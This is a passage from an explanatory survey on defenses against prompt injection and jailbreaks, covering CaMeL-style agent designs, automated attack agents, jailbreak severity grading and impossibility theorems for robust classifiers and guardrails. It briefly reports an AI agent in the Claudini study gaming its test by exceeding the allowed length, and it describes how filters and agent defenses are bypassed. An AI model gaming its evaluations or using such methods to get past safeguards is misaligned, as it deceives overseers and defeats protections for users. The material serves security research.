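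The attacker could still put a false account number in the bill. The separation between the two models doesn't prevent this, because the program is meant to read an account number from that file. CaMeL relies instead on its rules, which can block a payment when the account number came from an untrusted source. The protection therefore depends on how good the rules are, and someone has to write them for each setting in which the agent works.

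#### CaMeL under adaptive attack

Ma and colleagues included CaMeL in their 2026 tests, with five language models and 389 attack cases for each. Their adaptive attack succeeded in 0% to 1.8% of cases, almost the same rate as the fixed attack texts. We would expect this if an attack's wording doesn't matter.

All the successful attacks came from the travel setting, where an agent reads material such as hotel reviews. Some may have aimed only to influence what the agent told the user. CaMeL checks tool calls, so it would not stop a planted review from affecting a recommendation.

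CaMeL also made the agents much less useful. When there was no attack, the five models completed 63% to 90% of the users' tasks without a defense and 26% to 53% with CaMeL. GPT-4o-mini went from 38 of 57 tasks to 15. The loss was smallest with GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, so better models may reduce it. But some of the loss is probably built into the design, because the first model has to plan every step without seeing the material. For example, it can't plan the steps when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

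The problem was worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on it because that would have required writing many new rules. They cite the AgentDyn paper, which found that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model tested. The attacks never succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because an agent that does nothing is always safe from prompt injection.

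#### Similar designs

Ma and colleagues tested three other systems that limit an agent's actions:

- Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted actions, and fixed code enforces the list.
- DRIFT uses a language model to plan the agent's steps, and again to judge whether each new step fits the plan.
- ROPE traces the origin of each sensitive value in a tool call, such as a payment recipient, and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted material and not from the user.

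The table gives the higher of their two overall success rates, for fixed texts and for adaptive attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defense | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 15.2% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 7.7% |
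| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

All four systems cut the adaptive attack's success rate far more than the filters did. They also limit what the agent can do, by an amount that depends heavily on the tasks. Progent hardly affected the agent on AgentDojo but stopped it from doing almost anything on AgentDyn, so an engineer who tested it only on AgentDojo would have badly underestimated this effect.

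With this agent, adaptation clearly weakened only one of the four defenses, DRIFT. The adaptive attack succeeded more than twice as often as the fixed texts on both benchmarks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the language model that judges each step as the agent runs, since an attacker can try to persuade it just as they would try to get past a filter.

ROPE offers the best balance in the table. When its rules are correct, planted text can't supply a sensitive value, however the attacker phrases it, but some of the rules tested were too loose. None of the attacks worked in the banking setting, while the fixed texts succeeded 15.2% of the time in the office chat setting. Several of the researchers who ran these tests also helped develop ROPE, so it needs independent testing.

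The tests were fairly light, with only six rewrites per target. For Progent and DRIFT, the attacker also practiced against a different supporting model from the one in the final test, so Ma and colleagues call the measured success rates a lower bound. A determined attacker would look for gaps in the rules, and six rewrites are unlikely to reveal them.

### A proof for actions, a measurement for words

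*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, combines a proven defense with an unproven one and reports on each separately. The system ranks every input by its source, with the operator's instructions highest, followed by the user's request, then documents, then web pages. Anything that combines several inputs takes the lowest rank among them.

Ordinary code picks the task from the highest-ranked source and blocks any outside action unless the inputs that control it rank high enough. There are only a few ranks, so Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that no untrusted input can change the task or authorize an action. Because combining inputs never raises their rank, the proof extends to chains of any length. It assumes that the operator is honest, the code is sound and the inputs are labeled correctly, but it does not assume that the language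 model is trustworthy. Even a model that its supplier had secretly trained to help attackers could not authorize an action.

An untrusted web page can still influence the text of an answer, because the model has to read the page to use it. To limit this, the model first rewrites lower-ranked material as plain factual statements without commands, then receives each piece with a label showing its rank. On a set of new attacks against Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of attacks that failed from 27% to 94% and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4%.

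Under adaptive attack, the share of attacks stopped fell from 94% to 87%, so about twice as many got through. The proven limit on actions did not change. CaMeL's protection has a similar boundary, since its rules govern what the agent does and not whether its summary of a document is true. A proof of this kind can stop an attacker who wants money moved or files sent, but the language model is the only barrier to one who just wants the user to believe something false.

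## Is the published record a fair sample of defenses and attackers?

The published record is a reasonable sample of academic defenses that came without a proof, and most of those failed. It is a poorer guide to the safeguards of large developers, who keep much of their testing private, and to future attackers, who will have more automated help.

### How many defenses has anyone attacked?

A count of broken defenses means little without the total number of defenses. The closest figure to a total comes from the work of building a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and found 1,652 that might describe a defense against adversarial examples. Of these, 211 were clearly defenses, had public code and differed enough from one another to be worth including. The researchers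 got the code of only 46 papers to run after a few hours of work on each.

They also counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later studies had shown to be ineffective. Thirty is less than 2% of 1,652, but this is not a failure rate, because most of the other defenses have probably never faced an independent attack tailored to them. The 1,652 also includes papers that don't present defenses, because the researchers used a language model to sort the papers and accepted many false matches.

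The share of defenses that survive also depends on whether one counts papers or ideas. Adversarial training has held up, and the literature contains dozens of variants that differ in training method but look the same to an attacker. Counting each variant separately would add dozens of surviving defenses instead of one.

Studies that attack a whole group of defenses give better evidence than a running total of published results. Of the nine ICLR defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, seven failed wholly or partly and two held. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked were weaker than their designers had claimed. The researchers chose those thirteen to cover different ideas, not at random, but nothing suggests that they looked for easy targets. If the choice had been random, the true share of overstated defenses would be at least 79% with 95% confidence,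 because 0.79^13 ≈ 0.05.

The selection is easier to see in the 2025 study of twelve language-model defenses, which left out CaMeL and similar designs. Its high attack success rates therefore don't apply to those designs.

According to Carlini and colleagues, academics rarely consider breaking a single defense a research contribution, so attack papers tend to cover many defenses that fail for a shared reason. A failed attack on one defense must be even harder to publish. The published record is therefore missing some successful attacks and some defenses that withstood attack, and nobody knows which group is larger.

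### Who did the breaking, and how much work was it?

A few specialists did much of the published attack work. Carlini wrote or co-wrote four of the five studies behind the count of over thirty broken defenses, and he also worked on the attack on twelve language-model defenses. Expert attackers are the right test for a claim that no attack within a threat model works, but their results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The pattern of successful attacks doesn't depend on one circle of researchers, since other groups attacked the PDF detectors and the Go programs.

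The effort needed to break a defense varied widely. Carlini needed only tiny code changes to break the revised versions of Sabre, while the Go adversaries took thousands of GPU-days to train. Most image papers don't report the hours either side spent, so nobody can work out a typical ratio of attacker to defender effort.

A list of breaks treats all of these alike. A long list doesn't prove that a field is hopeless, since cryptographers also broke many candidate ciphers on the way to the ones now in use. But when a defense took months to design and an afternoon to break, the designer probably didn't attack it seriously.

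### Can a language model do the adapting?

If only a few experts can adapt attacks, most defenses will never face an adaptive attacker. Three recent studies tested how much of this work a language model can do.

#### AutoAdvExBench: breaking image defenses

AutoAdvExBench contains 75 image defenses, of which 51 are real research code and 24 are versions that researchers had rewritten as simple exercises for students. An AI agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual limits. The agent succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

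General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that followed the steps a human attacker would take. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 11 of the 51 real defenses and 13 of the 24 exercises. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the exercises but fewer of the real ones.

The attacks failed for reasons that had little to do with robustness, so the 40 defenses that survived can't all be counted as robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defenses running in the required form, and obtained usable gradients from 22. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of one software library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

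The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Even at the highest price, 11 successes in 51 attempts comes to about $17 per broken defense. The models date from early 2025, so the success rate is best read as a lower bound.

#### *Claudini*: inventing better attacks

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers from the MATS program, Tübingen and Imperial College London gave AI agents the harder task of writing new attack algorithms for language models instead of attack texts. The agents had 33 published algorithms to start from, a fixed amount of computing per trial and full access to the weights of the models they attacked. Each agent proposed an algorithm, tested it, read the result and tried again, usually for about 100 trials.

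One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best published algorithm got past it on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80%. The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which evolutionary search had already beaten on AgentDojo. An algorithm that Claude had developed on unrelated smaller models succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. This attack only had to make the model print a chosen word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful action.

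The computing was modest, not counting what was needed to run the agent. Each final attack on the safeguard model had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, or about 50 minutes on a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ a second. The 100 development trials had 10¹⁵ each, or 10¹⁷ in total, so the search for a better algorithm used less computing than one final attack.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. Without the library of published algorithms, Claude's best result on the development task was far worse. Late in one run, it began to game the test, for example by exceeding the allowed length, which improved its score in development but not on new requests. So *Claudini* is good evidence that an agent can do much of the expert work of refining a known type of attack, but weak evidence that it can find a new type. The algorithms also need the target's weights, which outsiders don't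 have for most commercial models.

#### *Adaptive Adversaries*: attacking without the weights

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests attackers who see only a model's responses. In its 21 scenarios, the defending model has tasks such as protecting a password or judging a paper submission fairly. A second language model writes an attack, sees the response and whether the attack succeeded, and tries again, up to 15 times. The defender is static because it remembers nothing from earlier attempts.

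Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each played both attacker and defender, for 945 contests. The attackers' first attempts succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defender. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

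More attempts would raise the success rate even without adaptation, so the researchers ran a control on three scenarios. With the same number of attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of 36. Learning from failure clearly mattered in those scenarios. But the designers had revised their scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which probably makes the gap between one attempt and 15 wider than it would be on randomly chosen tasks.

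With ordinary access to commercial models and a handful of attempts, the attackers failed about nine times in ten. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, and some attacking models refused to write certain attacks, so an attacker who was more persistent or used a model that didn't refuse would do better.

In a further test on three scenarios, defenders that remembered earlier attempts lost 31.5% of contests, compared with 57.4% for defenders that didn't. When the researchers replayed successful attack sequences word for word, 67.2% worked again on the same model but only 11.8% worked on a different one.

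### What counts as "broken"?

The attackers' success rate in those 945 contests depends on how it is measured. They almost never won on the first attempt and won 11.4% of contests overall, but they won at least once in 15 of the 21 scenarios (71%). The per-scenario rate is the relevant one for a secret that must never leak, and the first-attempt rate is relevant for a system that bans a user after one failed attack.

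Counting any failure as a break makes nearly every system look broken. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them scored lower on safety under jailbreak attack than in ordinary testing. The count has a clear denominator, but it doesn't separate small drops from large ones. The test was also static, since MLCommons used jailbreaks that were already public.

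Comparing the systems by price, as FAR.AI did, shows differences between them, and so does counting jailbreaks. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that 1,500 attacks on each model yielded 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those two, still counts as broken if any failure is enough, because AISI found universal jailbreaks in it.

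#### Grading by harm

None of these measures takes account of what the attacker gains. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, released a framework for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four factors:

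- **Capability gain:** 0 if the attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer, and 3 if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards.
- **Capability scope:** 0 if the jailbreak works for one specific task, and 3 if it works unchanged across at least two unrelated kinds of attack.
- **Ease of deployment:** 0 if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can run the attack with little effort.
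- **Ease of discovery:** 0 if finding the jailbreak takes great expense or privileged access, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The first two make up severity and the last two make up likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing new matters little, however easy it is to use.

Under these rules, the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score high on capability gain, because they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, and low on ease of discovery, because OpenAI gave the testers unusual help. A jailbreak of a weaker model might get the opposite scores, and calling both models "broken" hides this difference.

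The baseline for rating severity also changes over time. A similar draft scale that Anthropic published earlier in 2026 illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The number of severe jailbreaks could therefore fall from one year to the next even if no safeguard improved.

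The Forum's framework is a first version, and Kumari reported in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime. The framework also comes from the companies whose products it would grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because each serious jailbreak damages their reputation, and they want an independent body to do the grading. The grade can have serious consequences. They report that the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch over an alleged jailbreak that was narrow in scope.

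### Does the record make defenses look too weak, or attackers too weak?

There is a good case that the published record makes well-funded defenses look too weak. Many of the broken defenses were research prototypes, and many of the language-model tests used small open models. When testers treat commercial systems alike, the best ones do far better. The security company Gray Swan published such a comparison in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia, so an average across such systems would not describe either one.

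Outsiders see only part of the evidence on commercial safeguards. Gray Swan (2026) notes that much of the developers' own test data stays private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. For chemical and biological weapons, both companies require researchers to sign agreements not to publish their findings, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Although academic publishing favors successful attacks, these agreements keep some of them unpublished, so the best commercial systems may have strong public records partly because of secrecy. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in more outside testing, but anyone can check the terms he describes.

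The main reason to think the published record understates future attackers is that attacks have become cheaper. An attempt to break an image defense once took a specialist's time, but in 2025 it cost a few dollars. The agents in all three studies also now have more capable successors. *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

Defenders can use the same agents. *Claudini* proposes that nobody should believe a new defense's claims until the defense has survived an automated search like the one in the paper. If journals and conferences required this, the published record would also become a fairer sample, because designers would publish the results of serious attacks whether they succeeded or failed.

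## Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Many defenses have been broken, but that doesn't prove the next one will be. Several researchers have published theorems that seem to prove it, first for image classifiers and later for language models.

Such a theorem may support any of three claims: that a bad input exists, that an attacker can find it, or that an attacker can find it with little effort. For the linear detector with 1,000 inputs, the first claim is true, but the other two depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights needs one step to find an altered file that gets past the detector, while one who tries random changes has less than one chance in 10⁵⁴ on each try.

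### Concentration of measure

Most of the theorems about images use a geometric fact called concentration of measure. In many dimensions, almost every point of a sphere lies close to any set that covers half the sphere.

This isn't true of an ordinary globe. If we take the southern half of a sphere of radius 1 and add every point within a distance of 0.1, measured along the surface, about 45% of the sphere's surface is still left out. On the Earth, the added band would reach about 640 km north of the equator.

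On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture, the squares of each point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates. A height of 0.1 is more than five times the typical size, so almost no points are that high. The southern half and the same band together contain all but about one point in 70 million.

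By the isoperimetric inequality, of all sets that fill half the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when every point within a given distance is added to it.

### From the sphere to a classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used this inequality to prove a theorem about classifiers. Every input is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the classifier gives each point one label. Choose a class c whose label covers at most half the sphere. Let V_c be the peak density of that class relative to an even spread, so V_c is 1 if its inputs cover the whole sphere evenly and large if they cluster. Draw a random input from class c. With a probability of at least

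1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

the classifier either mislabels the input or gives a different label to some point within distance ε of it.

The proof takes four steps:

1. The region labeled c covers at most half the sphere, so the rest of the sphere covers at least half.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of that rest cover all but a share of at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
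3. Call an input safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no change of size ε alters the label. A safe input from class c must lie more than ε from the rest, so all the safe inputs fit into that small share.
4. Class c may crowd into the small share, but its density there is at most V_c times an even spread. The chance that a random input from the class is safe is therefore at most V_c times the share.

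None of these steps depends on how the classifier works, so the result holds for every classifier, including one with unlimited computing power.

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −3,071 × 0.01 / 2, or about −15.4, and the share is at most about 1.3 in 10 million. The formula is a simplified upper bound, about nine times the actual share for the hemisphere. At most 0.013% of the class is safe if V_c is 1,000, and at most 13% if V_c is one million. Above a V_c of about 7.4 million, the limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

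In 3,072 dimensions, a class needs very little clustering to reach a peak density of 7.4 million. Suppose all inputs in a class share the same signs on 23 particular coordinates and are otherwise spread evenly. Each shared sign halves the available space, so the class occupies one part in 2²³ of the sphere and V_c is about 8.4 million. Real images of one kind of object probably have far more in common than that.

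The theorem also counts some correctly classified points as adversarial examples. Suppose the two classes are the northern and southern halves of the sphere, and the classifier is perfect. Almost every northern point is within 0.1 of the south, and if an attacker moves it there, the classifier correctly calls it southern. People expect a small change to a photograph of a cat to leave it looking like a cat, which suggests that there are gaps between classes of photographs. If gaps wider than 2ε separate all the classes, a classifier that labels each point by the nearest class is safe everywhere. The theorem then implies only that the classes are clustered, with V_c of at least 7.4 million.

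#### Pictures fill a cube

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so pictures lie in a cube, not on a sphere. For changes measured in straight-line distance, Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube. In the corrected form given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the chance that an input is safe is at most

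U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U_c is the peak density of the class in the cube. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by eight brightness levels gives a distance ε of 1.74. The guarantee is then empty once U_c passes about 146,000.

Most tests of image defenses instead limit the change to each pixel value, and under that limit the cube theorem guarantees almost nothing. A better proof would not strengthen the guarantee much, because Shafahi and colleagues point to sets in the cube that come close to the bound they proved.

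### Related theorems

Other researchers proved similar results from different assumptions. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier that makes a few mistakes on inputs spread evenly over two concentric spheres. They related the classifier's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point.

On a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, if a classifier's mistakes cover 1% of the surface, the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake is at most about 0.04. If they cover only one millionth, the average distance is at most about 0.09. So a classifier that makes 10,000 times fewer mistakes might only double the distance an attacker has to cover.

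Three later theorems widened the range of data:

- Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, restate a general version that two of them had helped to prove earlier. In any space with strong concentration, a classifier with an error rate of even 1% has a mistake close to almost every input.
- Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi (2018) considered images that a smooth generator produces from random numbers on a bell curve, and showed that every classifier of such images is vulnerable.
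- Dohmatob (2019), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, covered classes that satisfy a mathematical condition on how costly it is to move probability around, as bell curves do.

These theorems concern whether bad inputs exist, and none describes how to find one. Shafahi and colleagues list computational difficulty as one way a classifier might escape attack even though adversarial examples exist. Gradient attacks have found bad inputs for ordinary image networks with little computation, but that is an experimental finding about those networks. For some pictures, a certified defense proves that no bad input exists within the certified radius.

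*Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) notes that an inevitability theorem can help designers, because they can escape its conclusion by breaking one of its assumptions. For example, a classifier that may answer "don't know" doesn't have to label the whole cube, so its labeled regions can be small and far apart. An attacker could still push pictures into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful but not wrong.

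### Do real images meet the conditions?

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested how much of the vulnerability of real classifiers can be explained by concentration. They looked for the region where a classifier's mistakes would leave it least vulnerable. The region had to contain a fixed share of the images, with as few other images as possible within reach of an attack. To build one, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and counted everything outside the boxes as a mistake. Then they enlarged the region by the largest change the attacker may make and counted the test images it covered.

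On MNIST, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel expanded the region from 1.35% of the images to 8.28%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a similar error rate on unaltered digits, and attacks fooled it on 10.70%, which is close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to eight brightness levels expanded the region from 14.22% to 29.21%, but attacks on the corresponding network succeeded on 52.96%, a difference that concentration could not account for.

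Later results suggest that better models could close much of the difference. The best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard now misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures and 24.7% under AutoAttack. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region containing 5.94% of the pictures that expanded to cover 18.13%. Their search may have missed regions that expand less, so the true minimum could be below 18%.

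#### Gaps between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images with different labels in several standard collections and found them larger than twice the usual attack limit. They proved that when classes are this far apart, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and robust up to the limit.

Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists, but theirs requires the distance from an input to every possible picture of each class. A CIFAR-10 training set contains only 5,000 pictures of each kind of object, so labeling a new photograph by its nearest training picture is much less reliable. The proof therefore doesn't show that training can produce a robust classifier.

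Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a related proof by Pal and colleagues (2023) that a robust classifier is possible only if at least one class occupies a share of the input space that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. A robust classifier does exist if the classes are clustered in this way and lie far enough apart.

#### Larger pictures

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then checked whether real pictures are clustered this tightly. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and pictures made by image generators, all at several sizes. For each class they measured the volume of a box around its images and wrote it as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. A larger λ means tighter clustering.

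Shafahi's theorem for the cube can guarantee adversarial examples here only if λ is smaller than about π times the average squared change in pixel value. Successful attacks typically needed an average squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001, so λ would have to be below about 0.0003 even for the largest of these changes. The smallest λ reported for any class was 0.66, more than 2,000 times that limit, and λ rose as the images got larger.

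The volumes are rough estimates, because the images used to calculate them are not a representative sample of all possible images. To get enough, the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or more originals. But the theorem falls short by such a wide margin that moderate errors in the estimates would not change the result.

So the data met the necessary condition for a robust classifier, but attacks still got easier as the pictures got larger. The researchers trained 64 models on each dataset, one for each combination of four network designs, four training or defense methods and four picture sizes. They measured the average squared change needed to fool the most robust model on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. That change fell by a factor of about six on food pictures and more than 20 on generated pictures as the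 size increased from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues had found a similar pattern with digits. They enlarged MNIST images by repeating each pixel, and proved that this doesn't reduce the change per pixel that an attacker needs to fool the best possible classifier. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool, which they attributed to training. They also found that CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose inputs have 3,072 values, were far more vulnerable than classifiers of digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels. They concluded that variety within a class matters more than the number of dimensions, and called the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

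### A robust classifier can exist and be hard to learn

Defenders may also be unable to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a two-class task for which a learner with unlimited computing time could find a robust classifier from relatively few examples. A simple linear classifier is easy to learn and accurate on unaltered inputs, but no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a classifier that resists even small changes to them. Statistical query algorithms learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples, and many standard training methods work this way or nearly so.

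Bubeck and colleagues designed their task to be hard, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble it. Their result still shows that adversarial examples could persist because a robust classifier is hard to learn, even where the geometry allows one. The compute estimates of Bartoldson and colleagues also suggest this. They predicted that current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people on CIFAR-10.

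Higham describes another result of this kind, by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić. Any method of training a network with a fixed design must leave some cases in which the network is either inaccurate or unstable, although stable networks exist. Because the theorem assumes a fixed design, a designer could respond by letting the design vary with the data.

### Theorems about language models

Text has no natural perturbation ball, so the proofs about language models use ideas from probability, cryptography and logic instead of geometry. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveyed impossibility theorems and found that some are too specific to be widely useful, or have hidden assumptions that limit their use. Three recent theorems about language models also depend heavily on their assumptions.

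#### Long prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a blend of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, whose weight, α, may be tiny. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the weights toward the part more likely to produce it. If α is above zero and the two parts differ enough, some prompt makes the badly behaved part dominate.

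Suppose α, the bad part's initial weight, is one in a million, and each sentence in a prompt is twice as likely under the bad part as under the good one. After 20 sentences, the odds of the bad part have risen by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so the two parts are about equally likely. After 30 sentences, the bad part is about 1,000 times as likely as the good one. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences, so training that makes bad behavior rarer without removing it gives limited protection.

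Real models may not divide into two such parts, or shift between them as neatly as the formula requires. The long prompt must also fit into the model's context window, the most text it can read at once. The theorem covers only the model, while commercial systems add classifiers that can block a conversation or an answer. The proof also takes the prompt's sentences from the bad part, which an attacker cannot access directly. So Wolf and colleagues proved that a bad prompt exists for a model that fits their description, but not that an attacker can find it.

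#### Weak filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) deals with filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a known number of steps and has no known shortcut. If an attacker hides a harmful request behind such a puzzle, the model has time to solve it and the filter does not.

Here the attacker can build the bad prompt with little effort, so all three claims hold under the theorem's assumptions. One assumption is realistic, since developers do screen most traffic with checks that take little computation. Others are less realistic. The theorem assumes that the model carries out a long, exact calculation and then acts on the result, but a developer could train it not to. It also assumes that the filter lets through text it can't interpret. A developer could refuse such text,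 which would turn away some harmless users, or give the filter more time. A check on the model's answers doesn't need to solve the puzzle in the prompt, so it needs a separate argument.

The study also covers filters stronger than the model, but the proof for that case requires the model to publish a key that attackers can use to hide their requests. A developer would have little reason to build such a model, although a model that an attacker had tampered with during training might publish such a key.

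#### Finite guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. NIST, the US government's standards agency, where Vassilev works, announced the proof in June 2026 after a journal published it. According to the announcement, there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules, and "it's just a matter of finding it".

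The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". For any n, this is true of all but finitely many prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer.

Suppose a checker could verify, for some prompt x, that every program that outputs x is longer than n = 1 million bits. Someone could then write a program that searches through pairs of prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a pair, and outputs that prompt. Writing n takes about 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, a program of about 10,020 bits outputs x, which contradicts the verified statement. So the checker can never verify these statements when n is large, although many of them are true.

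This argument does not establish the conclusion about guardrails. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without that information. Vassilev also takes x from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrail already blocks every prompt in the proof.

A counterexample is a chatbot that answers 100 fixed questions and refuses everything else. Its guardrail is finite, and no prompt gets past it. The chatbot isn't very useful, so a weaker claim limited to useful systems might be true, but the proof doesn't require the system to be useful.

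Vassilev gives a second theorem for systems with a finite context window. Such a system can receive only finitely many prompts, so in principle a complete list of the bad ones exists. As Vassilev points out, nobody could check so many strings, but this is because the defender's resources are limited, not because the task is logically impossible.

The conclusion may still be true of today's chatbots, and the universal jailbreaks that AISI found are better evidence for it than the proof is. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find bad prompts, and he advises continually updating the guardrails so that finding bad prompts takes too much effort.

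#### A gatekeeper for programs

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) reaches a more careful conclusion about a related problem. An AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. A program is safe if it never performs a forbidden action.

Some programs are safe only if a hard mathematical claim is true. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Pérez-Acle shows that no fixed set of rules with checkable evidence can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. Such rules could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this.

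Unlike Vassilev's conclusion, this result leaves the defender a way to stay secure. The gatekeeper can choose to approve only programs of a simple, recognizable form. It will then refuse many safe programs but never approve an unsafe one. CaMeL makes a similar trade-off by limiting an agent's actions, so the agent completes fewer tasks.

A time limit also helps, because the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation until the limit and see what happens. But this takes about as long as running the program normally, and Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case.

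His simulations show how much a gatekeeper's accuracy can depend on whether the attacker adapts. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a gatekeeper that watched each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. He then used a generator that reads a gatekeeper's code and writes a program, a few hundred characters long, that does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. He tested seven gatekeepers that took less time than a full run, each at eight time limits, and every one was wrong every time about the program written against it. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time limit was always right.

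One of the seven gatekeepers refused every program, so its only errors were refusing harmless ones. The gatekeepers that approved an unsafe program had to answer yes or no quickly, and the generator could read their code.

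## Why does cryptography have static defenses that last?

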